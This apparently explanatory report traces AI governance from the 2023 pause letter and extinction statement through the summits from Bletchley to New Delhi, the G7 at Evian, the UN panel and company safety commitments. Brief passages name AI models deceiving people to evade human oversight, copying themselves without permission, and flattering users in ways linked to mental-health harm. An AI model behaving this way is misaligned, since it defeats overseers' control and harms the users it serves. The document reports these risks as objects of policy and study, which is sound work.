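Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on the first day, and the institute counted 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. Yi Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and Marc Rotenberg, who helped write the OECD's principles, also signed. Few signatories worked for the companies that would have had to pause.

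Some early signatures were false. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, citing Vice, reports that the list had included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Chinese president Xi Jinping. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before its release and that people had maliciously added names. It then began verifying new signatories, but journalists had already reported on the unverified list.

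No major laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5, and in May he told senators that it had no plans to start within six months. He presented this as OpenAI's own schedule and complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Google announced in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and later claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Google is therefore the clearest case of a company doing what the signatories had asked it not to do. In July Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, which he had registered in Nevada two weeks before the date on the letter.

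For *Why They're Worried*, an MIT student project that was not peer-reviewed, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter. They received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Others wanted to alert regulators and the public, or to give companies an excuse to be cautious. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought companies had slowed down somewhat but admitted that nobody could know.

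About a quarter of those contacted responded, and they may differ from the rest. Still, the interviews show that the number of signatures is a poor measure of support for the pause itself. Any signatories the institute had not consulted during drafting could only accept or reject the whole text.

### The one-sentence statement

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a far shorter text on 30 May. Its signatories endorsed a single sentence of 22 words: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

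Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers and remedies. He told Roose that listing 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message (*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private. In a preamble, the centre said that people found it difficult to speak about the most severe risks and that it hoped to open up discussion (DW, *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

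More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), staff verified each signatory by email or personal contact. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Bill Gates. No leader from Meta signed, and CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or the AI company Hugging Face among the signatories.

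The signatories called AI risk a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not claim that an AI disaster is as likely as a nuclear war. The centre's press release blurs this distinction with a headline that puts the risk "on scale with nuclear war". Governments maintain international agencies and spend billions to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, so a sincere signatory should want something similar for AI. However, governments plan for those two risks partly from experience, and they have no comparable experience of an AI system that threatened human survival.

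The statement leaves out how likely extinction is and when or how it might happen. It does not name anyone who should act, or mention regulation, jobs or the power of large companies. Both people who wanted to ban advanced AI and executives who wanted their companies to build it first could sign it. The three chief executives did not promise any changes at their companies, and all three continued to develop more powerful models. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

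A survey two weeks later suggested that business leaders outside the AI industry were divided. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, questioned 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at an online meeting. CNN's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reports that 8% thought AI could destroy humanity in five years and 34% in ten. The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried".

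The headline figure of 42% was about 50 people at an invitation-only event. The question was about what AI could do, so an executive who thought the probability was one in a thousand could still answer yes. In a separate question, 58% said that concern about a catastrophe was not overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that concern about catastrophe was not overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered quickly.

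### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

Some of the strongest criticism of the pause letter came from researchers it cited. Its first footnote refers to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on large language models that led to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google. Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They accused the signatories of promoting hypothetical risks from imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring existing harms such as the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that make companies disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products generate. They also wanted artists, gig workers, migrants and other people affected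 by AI to have a say.

The four researchers overstated how much the letter omits. It mentions propaganda and job losses, objects to leaving decisions about them to "unelected tech leaders" and calls for watermarking, which the researchers had themselves recommended. But it proposes nothing for the workers who filter disturbing content, or for the artists and writers whose work companies used without permission. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that both short-term and long-term risks deserve serious attention (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

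In June an editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) explains the investment more simply, arguing that ChatGPT's success attracted both the investment and the fear. The philosopher Huw Price, who had signed the pause letter, replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price thinks society should accept no more risk than that from a technology that could kill everyone. Critics would therefore have to be almost certain that the danger isn't real to dismiss it. This is a good reason to study the risk of extinction,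 but it does not show that doing so takes no attention away from other problems.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second they rated the likelihood and impact of such outcomes, and in the third they rated all three.

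Reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, those who read about it rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where all groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

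The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They do not show how ministers, funders or newspaper editors divide their time, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also points out. The evidence on institutions is mixed. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave new grants to DAIR and to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, so this source of funding continued. But the British government devoted most of the discussions of risk at its November summit to catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

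Other British institutions resisted that emphasis. A House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In October 2023 a consultation at Windsor Castle deliberately left existential risk off its agenda. *AI* (2023), the St George's House report on the consultation, records that participants warned strongly against planning only for long-term risks.

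Warnings of extinction may not be the best way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that such warnings have not produced sustained public action. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people, and the results supported their view that more immediate harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise more concern.

### Whether the warnings served the companies

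Critics also suspected commercial motives, but they disagreed about who would benefit. The software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis pointed out in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* that a pause at GPT-4's level would mainly stop OpenAI while its competitors caught up. Musk had fallen out with OpenAI, which he co-founded, and his foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Musk may have had a commercial reason to sign, but that would not explain why thousands of academics signed.

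Critics of the extinction statement alleged regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. A licence would cost OpenAI little relative to its income but could shut out small companies and developers who publish their models for anyone to use. That October, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture. He had an interest too, because Meta published its models and would have suffered under strict licensing.

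OpenAI answered that licences should apply only above a high level of capability, and that smaller companies and open-source projects should be free to work below it. This would protect most start-ups, but not one that tried to compete directly with OpenAI. A desire for regulatory capture also cannot explain why Hinton, who had given up his job at Google, or Bengio, a university professor, signed.

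OpenAI's conduct in Europe is better evidence of self-interest. A week after asking the Senate for regulation, Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. *Time* magazine reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to soften the draft. The company could sincerely fear extinction and still prefer rules it could easily meet. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system of the kind OpenAI had sought in the United States, but Congress did not enact one that year.

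### How governments responded

In the week the pause letter appeared, UNESCO referred to it when urging member states to implement their 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO already wanted them to do. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded with their own letter. They found some of the institute's statements alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for the large general-purpose models behind systems like ChatGPT, and asked President Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a world summit. Their response is good evidence that the pause letter affected what legislators said, but the Parliament had begun discussing such models before the pause letter appeared.

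American senators took the idea of extinction less literally. At the May hearing, Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare. The extinction statement, published two weeks later, ruled out that reading. In July, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and Russell, who had all signed the statement.

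The most explicit citation came in September, when von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament. As ANSA (2023) reported, she called for a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A few days earlier she had told G20 leaders, in her *Statement by President von der Leyen at Session III of the G20* (2023), that "even the makers and inventors of AI" were asking politicians to regulate. The signatories had given her an argument for policies that had already been proposed. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and Canada and France had proposed a panel like the climate one in 2018.

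The British case is the hardest to judge. On 24 May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street, and the government's account listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. The extinction statement came out six days later, and Sunak replied publicly that the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. According to the UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, countries, companies and researchers would agree at the summit on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks. The announcement, which Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reprinted, mentioned the warning "dozens of leading experts" had issued the week before.

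The government therefore used the statement to justify the summit, but Sunak was probably considering a summit on extreme risks before the statement appeared. He had already heard about existential risk directly from three of the signatories, and the European legislators had called for a summit in April. Eight days is also very little time to conceive such a meeting and secure American support.

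## Summit and United Nations declarations, 2023 to 2026

Sunak's summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was the first in a series of international AI summits. Governments issued a joint text at each one. At Bletchley they warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In New Delhi in February 2026, about three times as many countries endorsed a text on adoption and access that does not contain the word "risk".

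### Bletchley and Seoul

The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), the countries recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from frontier models. The harm could come from people misusing a model or from a model not behaving as people intended. The countries were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

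This wording is weaker than the extinction statement from five months earlier, and a government could endorse the declaration and still think it absurd that AI could cause human extinction. The promises were also cautious. The word "appropriate" occurs nine times, and the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which left each country to decide whether to act. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, base national policies on it and support an international research network. On the economy, the declaration mentions inclusive growth and help for developing countries, but not unemployment or the market power of AI companies.

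King Charles opened the summit with a video message. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) records that he spoke of a "clear imperative" to keep the technology safe and hoped for a "lasting consensus". He presented his own principles three years later. South Korea agreed to co-host a short virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person meeting.

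At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement the next day. China endorsed neither document. The leaders now described safety as one of three interrelated goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

The ministers were nevertheless more specific about the dangers than anyone had been at Bletchley. Their text, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), gave two examples of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in making chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

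The ministers also planned to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe without added safeguards. One threshold might be that a model gives an untrained person enough help to grow a dangerous virus. Developers can test for that, but not for "catastrophic harm" in general. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan, so the work passed largely to the companies that had promised in Seoul to set their own thresholds.

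### The Paris statement and the two absent signatures

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* is a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026. The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's list (2025) leaves out Cambodia and prints Estonia twice, so it names only 57 different countries. It also includes organisations, such as the Partnership on AI and Hugging Face. Climate Action counted 61 countries, possibly because a few joined late.

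The signatories' first priority was to make AI more accessible and so reduce digital divides. They dealt more directly with economic risk than the governments at Bletchley or Seoul had, calling for innovation without market concentration and for a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. In a single three-sentence paragraph on safety, they commended the two earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep addressing the risks of AI to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation). The word "risk" appears nowhere else in the statement, but it appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, in line with the earlier summits.

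The new practical results included a platform to pay for data, models and audits that serve the public interest, founded by nine countries including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The International Energy Agency was also to run a new observatory on AI's energy use.

Business Standard reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The American government gave no formal reason at the time, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit makes the likely reason fairly clear. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The signatories called for coordinated international governance, gender equality and environmental sustainability, and reaffirmed their commitment to new United Nations bodies on AI. The Trump administration opposed most of these positions in other settings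 too.

A British spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the statement but found too little practical clarity on global governance and too little on national security. The American complaint was almost the opposite, since Washington wanted less governance. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States.

### Who endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and why the United States did

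India held the next summit in February 2026. Early reports gave different counts of the declaration's endorsers. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gave 81 in its headline and 88 in the article. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the Indian IT minister said the 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations. The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that lends to poor rural areas. The list in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh, which joined late.

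Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined. On 24 February the Indian ministry put the total at 91, as quoted in IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The government magazine New India Samachar repeated that figure in the second half of March in *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). The final count is therefore 89 countries and two organisations. The countries include Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, the United States and China.

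The text covers seven subjects, which the Indian hosts called chakras, from access to computing power to the use of AI in science. The governments "take note of" or "recognize" something voluntary under nearly every subject. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI is a framework for giving more countries access to basic AI resources. The Global AI Impact Commons is a platform for copying uses of AI that have worked elsewhere, and the Trusted AI Commons collects testing tools and benchmarks. The text is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times, but does not contain the words "risk", "harm" or "safety".

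Business Standard (2026) called trusted AI one of the declaration's key tenets, but the declaration's passage on it mentions only "potential security aspects", industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. The governments encouraged retraining but did not mention job losses. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) judged that the week produced large investment pledges but few binding commitments. Business Standard put the pledges for infrastructure alone at more than $250 billion.

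This wording suited the United States much better than the Paris statement had. MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, points out that the emphasis on voluntary measures and innovation matches the Trump administration's position. The omissions probably mattered as much. The New Delhi text does not mention human rights, gender, market concentration or the planned UN bodies, and it does not contain the word "governance". The governments also promised to respect national sovereignty.

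Wider access to AI could also help American exports. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the summit that developing countries were falling behind in adopting AI. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he offered them American technology, volunteers from a branch of the Peace Corps to help install it, and new financing. In the same speech he urged countries to reject global governance of AI. The United States wanted to sell AI abroad and avoid international rules, so it had little reason to object to the New Delhi text.

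Britain's position is harder to explain by its stated reasons, because it rejected the Paris statement for containing too little on governance and national security, then endorsed one with even less on both.

### The G7 at Evian

In June 2026, G7 leaders met in Evian, France, and invited company heads to a working lunch on AI, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The lunch's official theme was the "safe, rapid and effective deployment" of AI.

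In New Delhi, discussion of access had mostly concerned affordable computing and internet connections for poorer countries, but at Evian the question was whether rich countries such as Canada, France or Japan could rely on American models at all. A week earlier, the US government had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Mythos finds flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them but could also help attackers. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic suspended the models for every customer.

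The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, under which approved countries or companies abroad could use restricted American models for cyberdefence. President Macron expected progress within weeks and argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* reports that he also called regulation "imperative". Altman told the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his, though nobody at the meeting was proposing a specific law.

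The Straits Times reports in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that G7 leaders pledged in a joint statement to coordinate more closely on frontier AI. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how the technology could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that none of the leaders' nine declarations referred to the G7's own Hiroshima code for AI developers, although officials had updated the code's reporting framework a month before.

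The nine included a call to protect children online, including by making AI systems suit the user's age. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 14 commitments in the call and rated seven of them ambitious. In a separate assessment, the group found that digital matters made up 47% of all commitments at the 2025 G7 summit and a smaller share at Evian, but it judged the Evian commitments stronger in substance.

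The table compares the five meetings.

| Meeting | Endorsers | Most serious danger named | Growth and adoption | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, later also New Zealand | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | "severe risks", including weapons and evasion of human oversight | Innovation is one of three goals | Inclusivity is one of three goals |
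| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Risks to "information integrity" | Innovation should "thrive" without market concentration | First priority, to reduce digital divides |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 89 countries, the EU and one UN agency | None; "potential security aspects" | "Wide-scale adoption" | "Democratizing AI resources" |
| Evian, June 2026 | G7 leaders | Effects on financial stability and labour markets, still to be assessed | "rapid and effective deployment" | Allies' access to American models |

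### The safety institutes and their scientific report

The early summits left behind public institutes that test AI models, and a regular scientific report. Sunak announced the first institute, Britain's AI Safety Institute, a week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own during the summit. The Bletchley Declaration can't have caused the British institute, which came first. Both institutes test leading companies' models, often before release, for dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

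The international network of institutes is more closely linked to a summit text. In Seoul the leaders declared a "shared ambition" to create the network, and its members launched it in San Francisco six months later. The founders were Kenya and most of the governments that had signed the leaders' declaration. China was not a founder.

In 2025 the British and American institutes and the international network they belong to dropped the word "safety" from their names. In February, days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute. The minister responsible said it would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with instructions to concentrate on national-security risks and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of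 American companies. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, see the new names as part of a wider turn from safety to growth and competition. In December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The work changed less than the names. In May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. It had inherited similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its future role is less certain. In June President Trump signed an order that lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues explain that the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives CAISI's parent agency only a consultative role. They could not tell whether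 the new scheme would connect to CAISI's evaluations or operate separately.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a summary of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it could cause and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise its writers. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report does not recommend policies, and it notes that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

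The report divides risks into misuse, malfunction and society-wide effects. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting of policy specialists at which participants said that these categories now appear in Chinese AI law. The participants also discussed California's rules on reporting AI incidents, which draw partly on the report. If both accounts are right, the report has had more effect on law than any of the declarations. The claim about China needs checking, because it comes from unnamed speakers who did not identify the law. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi Declaration mentions the report, although a new edition appeared weeks before each summit.

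### The United Nations panel and dialogue

The summits were by invitation, and many poorer countries had no say in the first ones. Secretary-General António Guterres started a process open to every UN member by appointing a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its final report, published in September 2024, contains seven recommendations, as GZERO Media notes in *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. The body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office within the UN. It considered an international agency with its own powers but did not recommend one at that stage.

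A week later, 21 researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration, which calls for inclusive scientific cooperation on AI. Some signatories belonged to the advisory body, and Bengio was one of the two sponsors. An international scientific assessment therefore had largely the same supporters inside and outside the UN.

Governments agreed to the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy that the General Assembly adopted that same month. In August 2025 the Assembly decided how both would work. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the same month, which suggests that it objected more to permanent international bodies than to joint statements.

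The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented a preliminary report in July. The panel warned that policy-makers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health. According to its figures, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the panel's evidence.

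The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was the first AI forum at which all 193 UN member states could meet with companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions in the preceding six months. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why the summit texts, which governments write, shifted their focus from catastrophe to access. A country with few data centres and no leading AI company has more immediate use for computing power than for rules on models it can't build.

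The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Delegates held plenaries on four themes but agreed to no new duties. The dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any later session. The panel has a three-year term.

### Whether broad declarations build common ground

Supporters of such texts argue that governments establish shared expectations by repeating them. The most systematic evidence comes from a study of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024, reported in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025). The researchers found that the documents never used the language of competition, race or rivalry when discussing AI governance. Democracies, monarchies and authoritarian governments all presented AI as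 a matter for cooperation, even during the pandemic and the war in Ukraine.

Turobov concludes that this record gives governments common reference points and an institutional memory they can return to when tensions ease. But every G20 member has to accept a joint text, so neither the United States nor China would approve a sentence describing the other as a rival it must beat. Cooperative wording in such a document is therefore weak evidence of cooperation. Turobov does not explain how the team coded the passages, which makes the word "never" hard to check. He does acknowledge that the documents contain little analysis of who owns AI systems, who profits from them or how much market power the owners have, which is an important gap.

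The study ends in 2024, just before the consensus broke. The United States stayed away from the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, partly because of a dispute with South Africa's government, and declined to join the leaders' declaration. The declaration went further than earlier ones in tying AI to development, with passages on trustworthy data governance and building capacity in poorer countries. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that norms are hard to change once governments have agreed on them, so the United States risks having to follow rules that others wrote. The article also concedes that G20 declarations are non-binding and often aspirational. The risk would be serious if the G20's principles shaped markets as binding standards do, but American companies could keep selling AI in Johannesburg regardless of the declaration.

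The growing number of endorsers cannot be the main reason the summit declarations lost content between Bletchley and New Delhi, though the pattern fits critics' view that governments gain endorsers by removing content. Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi one, so 26 of its endorsers had already accepted the phrase "catastrophic harm". That warning was already missing from the Paris statement, which the United States did not sign. The hosts' priorities had changed from safety to development, and after January 2025 a new American administration opposed much of the earlier agenda. India chose a softer text with American support over a firmer one without it.

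Broad membership doesn't have to make a text vague. The UN panel reports to 193 countries, but its reports are far more explicit about risk than the New Delhi Declaration because scientists write them and governments don't have to approve each sentence. However, governments have not promised to act on the panel's findings.

Smaller groups have formed around the United States and China. In June 2026 the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington on a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. No Western country took part, and some of the specialists at the July meeting dismissed it as being for show. They also doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as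 responding to incidents involving openly published models. The two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so even a narrow agreement between them could affect more frontier development than a declaration supported by 89 countries.

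## How company safety commitments became policies and laws

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, where governments also made promises, sixteen AI developers agreed to publish rules for handling severe risks from their own models. By January 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish and follow such rules. Parts of the Seoul text resembled promises that companies had made to the White House in July 2023 and a code of conduct that the G7 had addressed to them that October.

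### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises:

- to have staff and outsiders try to make models misbehave before major releases, which developers call red-teaming
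- to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with other companies and governments
- to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to develop watermarks or other ways of identifying audio and images made by AI
- to publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for
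- to give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
- to develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Some of the promises were fairly detailed. When red-teaming their models, companies had to pay attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the control of physical systems and a model's capacity to copy itself. Others were so vague that a company could hardly break them, such as the promise on societal risks, in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The only pledge on economic risk was to support education and training for students and workers.

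The promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the text gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. They therefore covered no model already on the market, and a company could release one slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it. When the second group joined in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

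The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering largely the same issues took effect. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that nobody had specified who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public documents to score all 16 companies on the eight promises. They divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions that followed the original wording. The promise on model weights, for example, became three questions: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it.

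The team collected what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently answered every question for every company and agreed in about 76% of the 480 cases. The whole team resolved the disagreements.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%, although it had joined only five months before the cut-off date. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored nothing and none received full marks. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, which is harder to excuse because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

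The highest average score, 92%, was for identifying AI-made audio and images. Half of the companies made no models that produce either and received those points automatically. The other eight averaged about 84%.

Studies like this one are limited to what companies disclose, and Wang and colleagues excluded leaks and press reports. A company with excellent security would score zero on model weights if it never discussed its defences, but publishing every detail of them could weaken them. Scores can also be too high. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

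The scores also don't show that the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies published reports on their models' capabilities, but they had good reason to do that anyway to attract customers. The seven original signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The researchers suspect the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the promises better.

### The Hiroshima code and its reports

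The G7 governments, under Japan's presidency, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code contains eleven actions. Developers should assess and reduce risks before release, and watch for flaws and misuse afterwards. They should also report publicly on their systems, share information about incidents, and disclose their policies for managing risk. The other actions cover security, the labelling of AI-made content, research on risks, technical standards, the protection of personal data and intellectual property, and work on global problems such as health.

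Much of the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct came from the White House commitments. Under both texts, developers are to set up programmes against insider threats that match the protection of their "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both also contain the same remark that a model's ability to find software flaws has useful defensive applications. Inflection AI, which signed the White House commitments in July, noted in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* that the code built on those commitments and extended them beyond the United States.

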